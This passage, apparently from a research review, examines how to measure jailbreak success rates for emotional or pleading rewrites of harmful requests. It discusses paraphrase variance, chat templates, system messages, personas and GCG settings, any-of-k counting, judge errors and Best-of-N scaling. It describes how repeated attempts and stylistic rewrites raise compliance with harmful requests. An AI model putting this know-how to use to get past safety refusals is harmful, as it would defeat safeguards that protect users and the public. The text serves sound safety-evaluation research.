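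| Model | Original | English paraphrase | Highest single form | At least one of five forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 14.9 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 25.1 |

Paraphrasing changed the overall attack success rate by between −5.1 and +1.6 points. Only 6 of the 20 comparisons between a rewritten form and the original were statistically significant after correction, and most of those were decreases. However, results for individual requests changed in both directions, which the rate for any one form doesn't show. Between 5% and 13% of requests got a safe response in their original form and an unsafe one in at least one other form. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, no single form succeeded on more than 14.9% of requests, but at least one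 form succeeded on 27.8%.

To check for noise, the researchers ran the original prompts five times on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. No verdict changed, although 98% of DeepSeek's repeated responses were worded differently. Larsen reported flip rates of 5% to 12% at temperature 0, possibly because that study used smaller models, three verdict classes and a judge at temperature 1. Restricting the analysis to rewrites that kept the original intent barely changed the results. The same rewriting also made models newly refuse 6% to 18% of 250 harmless prompts, so rewording seems to change borderline decisions generally rather than specifically weaken safety.

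Wording sometimes matters less. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, studied refusals of harmless text-classification tasks by 16 models. They varied the model, the task, the persona in the prompt and the wording, and wording had the least influence. Several newer models refused almost nothing, so there were few borderline requests where a change of wording could change whether the model refused.

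### One plea is a sample of one

A plea can be worded in many ways, and an evaluator who tests one plea on 500 requests has tested only one wording. If the attack success rate rises by 3 points, the evaluator cannot tell whether the cause was pleading in general or something particular to that text, such as its length or one of its words.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) traces this error to a 1973 paper in which the psychologist Herbert Clark named it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers who commit it treat the words or sentences in their experiment as the only ones of interest, but draw conclusions about language in general. Persuasion researchers later argued over the remedy. One proposal was to test a single message per study and combine many studies afterwards. *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* instead defends using several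 messages in each study and treating them as a random sample in the analysis.

Messing takes the same approach to prompts. Reduced to requests, wordings and runs, his formula for the squared standard error of an average rate becomes

A ÷ N + B ÷ W + C ÷ (N × W) + D ÷ (N × W × K)

for N requests, W wordings and K runs of each combination. A is the variance between requests and B the variance between wordings. C measures how much the best wording depends on the request, and D is the variance between runs. With one wording, B stays at full size however many requests and runs the evaluator adds. If pleas differ from one another with a standard deviation of 2 points, this term alone contributes a standard error of 2 points with one plea, 1 point with four and half a point with sixteen. A study with one plea cannot estimate B at all.

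B may be small. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Messing found accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompt wordings. Safety tests give less reason to expect a small B. In a persuasion experiment by Meincke and colleagues, compliance with the control prompts alone ranged from 19% to 57%. Many studies of emotional prompts still rely on fixed templates, as *Say It Differently* (2025) does for styles such as fearful, sad and compassionate. *EmoRSS* uses 48 wordings of distress, so its results are much more likely to generalise.

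### Choosing and checking the wordings

Several people or text generators should write the pleas, since each writer has favourite phrases and stories. Writers who never see the harmful requests can write pleas that fit any of them, which also avoids refusals from chat models. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) wrote four variants of each of six manipulative framings for *Accessed, never disclosed*, a study of medical AI agents. Their acceptance rules, set in advance, required each variant to be close in meaning, keep the intent of the attack and use sufficiently different words. The last rule matters because near-copies of a plea add little to the test.

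It is hard to check that a rewording leaves the task unchanged. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, had a language model rewrite statements from a party game in four degrees of politeness. Two researchers examined 49 rewrites that had passed automated checks of meaning. Both judged the meaning intact in only 63% of them, and in just 1 of the 13 that used the most indirect style. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.77 on which style a rewrite used but 0.14 on whether it kept the meaning. Three narrower questions should give more consistent answers: whether the prompt still asks for the same thing, whether it states any new fact, and whether it offers a reason to help.

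Raters should also confirm that the messages contain the intended emotion. When AI agents wrote their own appeals for money in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), instructions to focus on a single person produced a named individual in 79.9% of messages, but instructions to focus on a group also produced one in 43.5%. The contrast was therefore weaker than the instructions implied, and an evaluator would have missed this without checking the messages.

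Evaluators should revise one set of pleas and report results on another, preferably by a different writer. If they revise pleas after seeing which ones succeed and report results on the same set, the final rates will overestimate how often pleading succeeds in general.

Any rewording can change the result, so an evaluator should test neutral paraphrases alongside emotional prompts. In their game experiment, Li and colleagues replayed the same moments with the original wording, a neutral paraphrase, and simpler or more elaborate language. Replaying the original wording changed 14.2% of the other players' votes, and the neutral paraphrase changed slightly fewer. Simpler and more elaborate language each changed about 4 percentage points more votes than the neutral paraphrase but only about 2 more than the replayed original. None of these differences remained statistically significant after correction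 for multiple tests. With only one of the two controls, the researchers could have drawn a stronger or weaker conclusion than the data support.

The Korean study shows what can happen with several neutral versions. It ran the bare requests and also two versions with neutral introductions. On Qwen3-32B, the neutral versions led to safety violations in 5.1%, 6.4% and 9.0% of runs, and the urgent version without procedural instructions in 8.3%, inside the neutral range. On the two smaller models, the urgent version exceeded all three neutral ones. One of the neutral introductions asked the model to review the request calmly, which may itself encourage caution. (The bare requests came from a separate set of runs.)

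A full set of comparisons for a plea that tells a story would look like this:

| Prompt | What it adds to the previous row |
|---|---|
| Original request, run again | Random variation between runs |
| Neutral paraphrases | New words for the same task |
| Request with neutral text as long as the plea | Extra text |
| Request with the story told flatly | Facts and reasons |
| Request with the story told as a plea | Emotion |

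The last two rows matter most, because if a flat account of the missing sister works as well as a desperate one, the model responded to the reason, not the distress. Each row except the first needs several wordings.

Testing every wording with every request soon requires a lot of runs, but it isn't necessary. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues had 135 combinations of persona and wording, and randomly assigned ten of them to each text. An evaluator can assign pleas to requests in the same way, as long as each plea is paired with a similar mix of requests.

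### Reporting the spread

Suppose an evaluator tests eight pleas on the same 200 requests, with one run each, and gets attack success rates of 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 11%. The mean is 6% and the standard deviation across wordings is 2.6 points. For these requests, the standard error of the mean is 2.6 ÷ √8, or about 0.9 points.

Some of the 2.6-point spread between wordings is noise between runs. For a rate of 6% on 200 requests, that noise has a standard deviation of at most 1.7 points. Subtracting its variance from the observed variance leaves a true spread between wordings of at least 2 points. Repeated runs would narrow this estimate.

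The plea with the highest success rate, here 11%, matters because an attacker can choose which plea to send. Chance also inflates this figure the most. If all eight pleas had a true rate of 6%, run noise alone could push the highest observed rate above 8% on average. Testing the top plea again and using only the new runs gives a fairer estimate. The highest rate also tends to rise with the number of pleas tried, so a report should state that number. It should also compare the highest rate among eight pleas with the highest among eight neutral paraphrases, rather than with the rate for a single neutral prompt.

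## Prompt format, system prompts and where the emotion is placed

Two evaluators can send the same plea word for word and still give the model different inputs, because software adds text around the user's message. Published prompts often leave that text out. The input also depends on whether the evaluator puts the emotional wording in the system message or before, inside or after the request.

### What the model receives

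The chat template joins the system prompt, the user's text and the markers between them into one sequence of tokens. The markers are control tokens, which ordinary typing does not produce. The template also sets the spaces and line breaks around the markers.

Sclar and colleagues showed in 2023 that changing a prompt's format can alter a model's scores even when the meaning stays the same. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) varied the character that separates the examples in a prompt. Telling the model which separator to expect raised average scores by 1.5% to 27.9%, but fine-tuning on randomly varied separators did not make models less sensitive. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) added invisible characters to the end of 164 programming problems. A 7-billion-parameter model solved between 0% and 34% of them, depending on the ending. Two line breaks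 brought the score close to zero, because the characters at the end of a prompt affect how the software divides it into tokens.

Both studies measured correct answers, not refusals. A chat template puts a fixed marker after the user's text, so a stray line break at the end of a plea should matter less than it did in the programming test.

Most model files contain their own template. If the program that runs the model supplies the template instead, two versions of that program may format the same prompt differently. *ASCII Attack* (2026) describes this risk and tested an attack with and without a template. The attack succeeded on 82 of 320 attempts with the template (25.6%) and on 43 without it (13.4%). But 77% of the responses without a template were degenerate text, and these made up most of the successes the judges counted, so this gap is not evidence of whether the template makes the model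 safer. Searching for refusal phrases, which degenerate text rarely contains, gave a larger apparent effect of 52.5 points.

### One attack in six configurations

Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six configurations, using the same 100 harmful requests each time.

| Chat template | Token filter | Precision | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's | Strict | 16-bit | 77% |
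| Hugging Face's default | Strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta's | Standard GCG filter | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta's | Strict, non-ASCII characters allowed | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta's | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system message | Strict | 16-bit | 47% |

The token filter rejects attack strings that no user could type. Precision is the number of bits used to store each model weight, and many people run models at 8 bits to save memory.

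Compared with the top row, changing only the template raised the rate by 8 points, and changing only the precision lowered it by 6. With 100 requests, each rate has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance could explain either difference. Chance can't plausibly explain the 30-point fall when the system message was removed.

These differences may not carry over to emotional prompts, because GCG depends on exact tokens. It searches for a string that makes the model begin with a set phrase such as "Sure, here is". Llama 2 starts every response with a whitespace token. When Beyer and colleagues left that token out of the set phrase, GCG's success rate against Llama-2-7B after 250 steps was 63%, compared with 91% with the token included. The mistake is hard to spot because the token disappears when software converts the response to text. Emotional prompts don't target a set phrase. They are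 also usually tried only once, while Beyer and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of many attempts succeeded. Nobody has run the same six configurations with emotional prompts.

### What the system message changes

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, asked whether a system message helps a model recognise harm or only makes it refuse more of everything. They gave 13 models eight kinds of system message, each at three levels of detail, and kept the requests fixed. Two formulas separate the possibilities:

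d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means refusals better separate unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower c means the model refuses more of both.

The system messages mainly changed c. It averaged 0.30 when the message told the model to refuse harmful requests and 0.55 when the message told it to answer directly, and it was lower with the refusal message for all 13 models. Differences in d′ were smaller and less consistent. If d′ is 2.4 in both cases, a model refuses about 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones at the lower c, and 74% and 4% at the higher c. Moving from the higher c to the lower would therefore reduce the share of unsafe requests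 that are not refused from 26% to 18%, although the model would be no better at recognising harm. That share is not quite an ASR, because it includes clarifying questions and safe alternatives. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only 28 to 30 requests, so the evidence comes mostly from ten open-weight models.

A system message can also change how much a framing matters. *PsychoSafe* (2026) tested a safety-oriented system message on a Qwen3.5 model with rewritten harmful requests from SORRY-Bench. Average compliance fell from 25.4% to 19.0%. Compliance with requests rewritten as logical appeals fell about twice as much in percentage points, from 59.3% to 46.2%. If the system message has a similar effect on emotional pleas, tests without one will overestimate the framing effect in a product that uses a message like this.

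The same instruction can have opposite effects on two models. Miao and colleagues tested a published prompt for reducing needless refusals on benign requests from distressed users. It cut refusals from 21.4% to 15.1% on Llama-3.1-8B but raised them from 22.9% to 41.2% on Qwen3-8B.

Testing neutral and emotional prompts under identical settings removes only part of this problem. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses a paired design of this kind for jailbreaks. Each harmful prompt is sent to a model both plain and inside an attack, both responses are scored the same way, and the difference is reported. Pairing cancels the effect of any setting that shifts both rates equally, but not of one that makes the attack itself stronger or weaker, as the *PsychoSafe* message seems to have done with persuasion.

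Across eight open-weight models, the attacks raised the unsafe-response rate from 11.1% to 18.7%. However, three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including the sampling settings, judge errors and refusals triggered by the look of a jailbreak rather than its content. Emotional framing can lower the unsafe-response rate for the same reasons.

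### Personas in the system message

Even a system message unrelated to safety can change an ASR. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with five personas, one for each Big Five personality trait. They use "operational state" to mean the condition that earlier context puts a model in. They created five states by putting a different persona description in the system message for each, and a sixth state had no persona. They generated jailbreak prompts for 50 requests without a persona, then sent those same prompts to the model in all six states at temperature 0.

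The table gives the ASR in per cent for four of the seven models under LAA, an attack that refines a prompt using the model's token probabilities.

| Model | No persona | Open | Conscientious | Extravert | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 | 14 | 58 | 16 | 10 | 44 |
| Llama-2-13B | 14 | 38 | 14 | 18 | 6 | 22 |
| Llama-3-8B | 88 | 84 | 76 | 80 | 72 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 82 | 86 | 38 | 52 | 72 |

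No trait consistently raised or lowered the attack success rate. The conscientious persona raised it by 56 percentage points on Llama-2-7B and lowered it by 12 on Llama-3-8B. Without a jailbreak, the rate was 0% in every state, so the personas affected it only when an attack had already weakened the refusals.

Park and colleagues stress that in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one persona had a higher ASR than no persona, but chance alone would produce 17 or 18 such cases. If the six conditions were interchangeable, the one without a persona would rank highest only about one time in six. The jump from 2% to 58% is too big to be chance, and it reappeared on a larger set of 520 requests from the same source (1.5% to 53.9%). On two other collections of harmful requests, though, LAA never succeeded against Llama-2-7B in any state.

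The exact wording of a persona also affects the ASR. On Llama-2-13B, the original agreeable persona lowered the ASR from 14% to 6%, but the ASR averaged 18.4% across ten paraphrases of it. An evaluator who tested only the original wording would have concluded that agreeableness protects this model.

Part of the effect may come from having a system message at all. Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts from a public collection, such as "English Tutor" and "Data Analyst". On Llama-2-7B, every role and every persona gave a higher ASR than the 2% without one, and the creative writing coach reached 86%. Testing a bland system message of the same length would show how much of the increase is due to the roles themselves.

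Park and colleagues propose summarising the spread with a State Sensitivity Indicator, equal to 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the ASR across states. Llama-3-8B scores 0.88 and Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.62, although their rates without a persona are almost the same. The indicator is easy to misread because a model that nearly always fails also looks stable. For example, Vicuna-7B scores 0.98 with an ASR of at least 94% in every state. Listing the lowest and highest rates is clearer.

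Temperature affected the gaps between states differently for each attack on Llama-2-7B. Under LAA, the six attack success rates were furthest apart at temperature 0 and converged as temperature rose. The rate without a persona rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1. Under AutoDAN, which evolves hand-written jailbreaks, the rates started close together and spread apart. A third attack, PAIR, showed no clear trend. Evaluators studying how a persona affects a deployed model should therefore test it at the model's deployment temperature.

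### Emotion before, inside or after the request

The neurotic persona assigns anxiety to the model ("You feel like you're constantly on edge"), whereas a plea expresses the user's own feelings in the user's turn. Most users can't edit the system message, so results from emotional system messages, such as those in the FreakOut-LLM study of stress, don't measure what a pleading user could achieve.

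*EmoRSS* put the emotion in the user's turn, directly before the request. Its control was the same request with a calm opening, rather than the bare request, so the comparison separates the effect of distress from that of extra text. For example, one pair of openings described a stomach that was "at ease" or "knotted with anxiety". Two of the eight templates in each of the six families appeared only in the test half of the data, so the results do not depend entirely on wordings that Miao and colleagues had used to develop their method.

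| Model | Benign requests refused: calm | Benign requests refused: distressed | Harmful requests answered: calm | Harmful requests answered: distressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 22.9% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 21.4% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are averages over three sets of requests. Qwen refused 19 more of the 128 benign requests when the user sounded distressed, while Llama refused only three more. The 0.5% for harmful requests represents one response.

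The rise on Qwen is probably overstated as well. Miao and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it had a phrase such as "I'm sorry" at the start, so the count could include responses that said sorry to hear the user was anxious and then answered the question. This rule gave 27 refusals among Qwen's responses to distressed users. In a separate annotation of the same kind of responses, only 18 failed to answer, and 10 of those were comforting replies rather than refusals. The calm versions were not annotated in this way, but even if Qwen answered all of them, distress raised the share of unanswered requests by at most 14 points, compared with a 17-point rise in refusals under the phrase rule.

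Miao and colleagues then had Qwen3-8B rewrite the distressed prompts to make the emotion part of the request itself. The table shows how the models responded to the benign ones.

| Model and placement | Refused | Comforted without answering | Total unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before the request | 25 of 128 | 5 of 128 | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, woven in | 7 of 124 | 34 of 124 | 33% |
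| Qwen3-8B, before the request | 8 of 128 | 10 of 128 | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, woven in | 2 of 124 | 36 of 124 | 31% |

Weaving in the emotion left more requests unanswered on both models, but an evaluator who counts refusals would conclude that it made them more helpful. The same mistake can inflate an ASR, because a judge that treats every response without a refusal phrase as a success will count a comforting reply to a harmful request as a successful attack. When responses were judged by whether they helped with the request, each model complied with only 2 of 122 harmful requests that had the distress woven in.

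Weaving also changes the wording of the request, so this experiment does not isolate placement. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, tested the two separately on school mathematics problems. They put a short emotional sentence before, within or after each problem and tried six emotions on four models. For any one model and emotion, accuracy differed by no more than 1.4 points between the three positions. Paraphrasing the problem lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points.

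That suggests the rewriting, more than the position, could explain the change in *EmoRSS*. But Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on mathematics problems, which give a model no reason to refuse. A test of how placement affects safety would put the same sentence at different positions around an unchanged harmful request, and no published study seems to have done this.

*Say It Differently* found much larger effects on harmful requests than *EmoRSS* did. Its natural-sounding rewrites raised the ASR by up to 30 points on Qwen2.5-14B and Ministral-8B, and worked better than fixed templates. The two results need not conflict, because the papers made different comparisons. *Say It Differently* compared the original requests with rewrites in many styles, not only distress, while *EmoRSS* kept the request intact and compared distress with calm.

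### Settings to report

Another evaluator can reproduce an ASR only with the same inputs and the same scoring. Beyer and colleagues ask researchers to document precision, tokenisation and chat templates. They also state their own settings: temperature 0, 16-bit weights, the version of the software library, the judges' pass marks and the fact that they judged each response in full. For a test of emotional framing, a report should give:

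- **Model:** the exact version, the numerical precision and the software that ran it, with its version number. For a hosted model, the provider, the model's identifier and the dates of the test.
- **Template:** where the chat template came from, and any changes to control tokens or whitespace.
- **System message:** the full text, or a statement that there was none. Some templates insert a default message, so an empty field does not prove that the model received nothing.
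- **Sampling:** temperature, other sampling settings, seeds and the maximum length of a response.
- **Emotional text:** every wording, who or what wrote it, whether it was in the system's or the user's turn, and its position relative to the request.
- **Neutral comparison:** the bare request, a calm opening or another text of the same length.
- **Judge:** the model and version, its instructions and temperature, the pass mark, and how it treats comforting replies, partial help and broken text.
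- **Counts:** the number of requests, wordings, runs and attempts behind each rate.

Evaluators can publish all of this even if they keep harmful material private, as Maple and colleagues do with their attack prompts. For an open-weight model, it also helps to print one harmless example exactly as the model received it, including control tokens and line breaks. That would reveal a missing system message or misplaced space that a written description could easily omit.

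## How counting repeated attempts changes the rate

An evaluator can raise an attack success rate from 5% to 40% with the same model, prompt and judge by running each request ten times and counting it as a success if any run succeeds. Published rates often differ in how they count repeated attempts, and this affects tests of emotional framing whenever they try several tones on each request but ask the neutral question only once.

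### Any-of-k and all-of-k

Take one request with success probability p, and suppose that the runs are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds of the next. A single run fails with probability 1 − p, and k runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k runs succeed is p^k. Averaging over requests gives the two rates:

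any-of-k rate = mean over requests of 1 − (1 − p)^k

all-of-k rate = mean over requests of p^k

With k = 1, both are simply the mean of p, which is the one-shot rate. With larger k they move apart, by an amount that depends on how the success probabilities are spread over the requests. Here are two models tested on 100 requests:

| Model | Success probabilities | One-shot | Any-of-10 | All-of-10 |
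|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 on every request | 5% | 40% | about 0% |
| B | 1 on five requests, 0 on the other 95 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Counting any success in ten attempts makes A look eight times as vulnerable as B. Requiring ten successes makes A look perfectly safe.

For a given one-shot rate, the any-of-k rate is highest when every request has the same p and lowest when each p is either 0 or 1. The reverse is true of the all-of-k rate. A model with a one-shot rate of 5% could therefore have an any-of-10 rate anywhere from 5% to 40%.

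Which rate matters depends on who is asking. The one-shot rate describes an ordinary user who asks once and accepts the response. Someone who keeps opening new chats until the model gives in faces the any-of-k rate. The all-of-k rate is relevant to a person who wants a dependable exploit, for example a prompt to build into software or pass on to others. None of them is the true attack success rate. (The ten-verdict rule that Monteuuis and colleagues used was an all-of-10 count of judge verdicts.)

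The framing effect also depends on the number of attempts, k. Suppose a plea doubles every request's chance of success per attempt from 1% to 2%. The effect is 1 percentage point with one attempt, 9 points with ten and 23 points with a hundred. With five hundred attempts it is less than 1 point, because by then nearly every request succeeds with or without the plea.

Both formulas assume a fresh chat for each attempt. If a user pleads again in the same conversation, the model's earlier refusals are part of its input, and the attempts are no longer independent.

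### Comparing like with like

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing attack success rates is meaningful only if the rates estimate quantities that are worth comparing and each rate measures its own quantity accurately. More data does not help with the first condition. In their analogy, a higher two-year survival rate on a new drug than three-year survival rate on an old one would not show that the new drug is better, however large the trial.

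Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates on Llama-2-13B of 89% for its own attack and 31% for GCG. The GCG rate came from one response per request, produced with the last attack string after 500 steps of search. For their own attack, Huang and colleagues sampled eight responses at each of 49 combinations of sampling settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge ruled only on that one. In effect, the paper compared the rate of at least one success in 392 attempts with the rate of success in a single attempt. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the gap is poor evidence that the new attack was stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would count GCG as successful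 if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps worked.

To examine the claim that some sampling settings make models more vulnerable, they then drew 49 responses at each of the 49 settings from two Llama 2 models for 100 harmful requests. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

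The success probabilities of individual requests explain the difference. As the temperature went up, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and the mean hardly changed. Over 49 attempts, though, a small chance is often enough for at least one success.

Suppose 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do. The one-shot and any-of-49 rates are then both 20%. If instead 10 requests succeed nine times in ten, 55 succeed one time in five and 35 never succeed, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but the any-of-49 rate is 65%.

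Repeating unmodified requests can also work about as well as elaborate jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks on eight models. They made about 50 attempts per request with each jailbreak, but only one with the unmodified request. On Llama-2-7B, the unmodified requests succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests 50 times each at temperature 2.0, at least one response succeeded for 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the original study reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60% on Llama 2. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough.

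The 83% also overstates the danger, because many of the 160 requests were barely harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests in the political category and found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy for one, be borderline for seven and be clearly acceptable for two. The figure still works as a baseline, because the jailbreaks were tested on the same requests. The researchers recommend that anyone who reports an any-of-k rate for a new attack show that it beats repeating the plain request k times.

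Their second condition, accurate measurement, depends largely on the judge. If α is the true success rate, the expected ASR is

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly passes) × (1 − α)

Two models with a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50% can get different scores from a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If the judge correctly labels 76% of successful attacks on the first model and counts 16% of failed attacks as successes, the expected measured ASR is 46%. If those figures are 90% and 30% for the second model, its expected measured ASR is 60%.

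Counting repeated attempts magnifies the effect of a judge that mistakes refusals for successful attacks. If a model always refuses and the judge wrongly passes 1% of its refusals, the measured success rate is 1% for a single attempt. The any-of-100 rate, which counts a request as a success if any of 100 attempts passes, is 63% if the errors are independent. Real errors tend to cluster on particular requests, which reduces the inflation, but a judge that is accurate enough for single responses may still be too lenient for an any-of-k count.

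Papers can use the same term for different counts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" can mean either the share of requests that at least one attack prompt breaks or the success rate of the single best prompt across all requests. In a test of emotional tones, the first meaning allows a different best tone for each request, while the second measures how often the best single tone succeeds across all of them.

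### Eleven tones against one neutral prompt

In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai rewrote harmful requests in eleven tones: angry, curious, pleading, fearful, flattering, compassionate, passive-aggressive, polite, sad, scolding and threatening. They made one set of rewrites with fixed templates and another with GPT-4.1, which produced more natural text. They sent both sets to 16 models at temperature 0 and had GPT-4.1 judge the responses. Their abstract reports that changing the style raised attack success rates by up to 57 percentage points.

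On the 200 requests from HarmBench, the paper's tables give these averages over the 16 models:

| What the rate covers | Mean ASR |
|---|---|
| Neutral request | 10.4% |
| Template rewrites, main table | 19.8% |
| GPT-4.1 rewrites, main table | 36.1% |
| Average of the eleven tones, taken singly | 7.4% |
| Most successful single tone (curious) | 13.8% |

The main table almost certainly counts a request as broken if any of the eleven tones breaks it. The paper's formula for ASR does not state this rule, but every HarmBench rate in the main table is a multiple of 0.5%, which is one request in 200. A rate over all 2,200 rewritten prompts would also produce figures such as 19.3%. The paper also describes the largest rises as evidence that "at least one linguistic style can reliably bypass safety mechanisms". An average of 36.1% is hard to explain otherwise if no single tone averages more than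 13.8%.

The table might instead show each model's most successful tone, which would also give multiples of 0.5%. But then the typical model would have to comply with 36% of requests in one tone and about 4% in each of the others, and the most successful tone would have to differ widely from model to model.

The headline gap of 57 points compares the success rate across eleven attempts with the rate for a single attempt. It comes from Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that helped with 14 of the 200 neutral requests (7.0%). For 129 requests (64.5%), at least one of the eleven GPT-4.1 rewrites worked. The gap is useful for estimating how often a persistent user willing to try eleven tones would succeed, but it does not mean that a single frightened or pleading version of a request is 57 points more likely to succeed than a neutral one. It is also the largest gap in the table, and the average rise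 on HarmBench was 26 points. The rises of up to 30 points mentioned earlier for other models come from the same kind of count.

Some of the increase would probably appear without any emotion. At temperature 0, sending the same neutral request eleven times would add little, but eleven neutral paraphrases would each succeed on a slightly different set of requests. If each worked on 7% of requests and no two worked on the same one, together they would succeed on 77%, more than the eleven tones did. Real paraphrases overlap a great deal, so their combined rate would be lower. GPT-4o-mini's rate more than doubled when Zhou and colleagues counted five forms of a request instead of one, although two of those forms involved Chinese. The models and forms differ between the studies, so subtracting one result from the other would not show how much of the increase is due to tone.

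Panda and Rai ran something close to the missing control when they tested a defence in which GPT-4.1 turned the emotional rewrites back into neutral language. On HarmBench the average rate fell from 36.1% to 11.0%, almost the same as for the original requests. They take this as causal evidence that style, not incidental rewording, drives much of the effect. However, they do not specify how many neutralised versions of each request the 11.0% covers. If it counts a request as broken when any of eleven versions succeeds, they have a good case. If it covers only one version per request, the rate would have fallen anyway because there were fewer attempts. GPT-4.1 may also have softened some requests while neutralising them.

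Judge errors may also raise the any-of-11 rate. When Panda and Rai compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with human ones on 400 responses, 1.5% of the 400 were safe responses that GPT-4.1 had labelled unsafe. Over eleven responses, independent errors at that rate would give about 15% of requests at least one false unsafe verdict. The actual inflation must have been smaller on at least two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Phi-4-mini, because their any-of-11 rates were only 7.0%.

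The results for single tones are more relevant to emotional framing. On HarmBench, averaged over the models, fearful prompts succeeded 13.2% of the time, compassionate ones 12.2%, sad ones 9.8% and pleading ones 4.7%. Taken at face value, fear added about 3 points to the neutral rate and pleading subtracted about 6.

The table of single tones also lists successes on requests that had failed when asked neutrally. For fear, these were 9.7% of the total. The remaining successes, 3.5%, had also worked neutrally, so about 7% worked when asked neutrally but failed when the user sounded afraid. Reporting only the 9.7% would leave out those losses.

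These figures need caution because the single-tone table does not fit well with the main table. On a second collection, JailbreakHub, neutral requests succeeded 32% of the time on average, but the highest rate listed for any tone is 12.8%. Either every tone more than halved the success rate, or the two tables use different denominators. The paper also does not specify whether the single-tone figures cover the templates, the GPT-4.1 rewrites or both.

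Releasing one verdict for each combination of model, request and tone would answer most of these questions. A rerun with eleven neutral paraphrases per request would answer the rest, because subtracting the any-of-11 rate for paraphrases from the any-of-11 rate for tones gives the framing effect for a persistent user.

### How success grows with attempts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) made large numbers of attempts a standard part of jailbreak testing. Its attack, which Monteuuis and colleagues later reused, randomly alters the request on each attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of 159 harmful requests when asked once, without changes. It complied at least once with 41% of them within 100 altered attempts, and with 78% within 10,000. An imperfect judge is a particular concern with so many attempts, so Hughes and colleagues checked every apparent success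 by hand and reclassified the false alarms.

When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time. A model can therefore have a high any-of-k rate and an all-of-k rate near zero, as model A does.

The attack success rate (ASR) rose with repeated attempts, and −log(ASR) fell roughly as a power law in the number of attempts. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 points. The predictions tended to be too low for models with high final rates.

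The shape of the curve is surprising at first, since the chance that one request survives k attempts, (1 − p)^k, shrinks much faster than a power law. But the requests that remain after many attempts are the ones with very small p. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) works out the consequence. If the density of success probabilities near zero is c × p^(α−1), then for large k

1 − any-of-k rate ≈ c × Γ(α) × k^(−α)

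Γ(α) is the gamma function, which is constant for a given α. The derivation replaces p with z/k, which turns (1 − p)^k into approximately e^(−z) and leaves k^(−α) as a factor in front. A smaller α means more requests have p near zero. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, α is 1, and about 1% of requests fail on all 100 attempts. If α is 0.5, making ten times as many attempts reduces the number of requests that fail every time by a factor of only 3.2. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) had already reached the same result while studying repeated attempts at mathematics problems and jailbreaks.

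Evaluators can use the same idea to estimate the any-of-k rate for a large k from a small test. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) makes a few attempts per request, fits a Beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) to the success probabilities, and calculates the rate for more attempts. For example, a Beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 9.5 has a mean of 5%, like models A and B, but most of its requests have a success probability near zero. It gives an any-of-10 rate of 31% and an any-of-100 rate of 71%.

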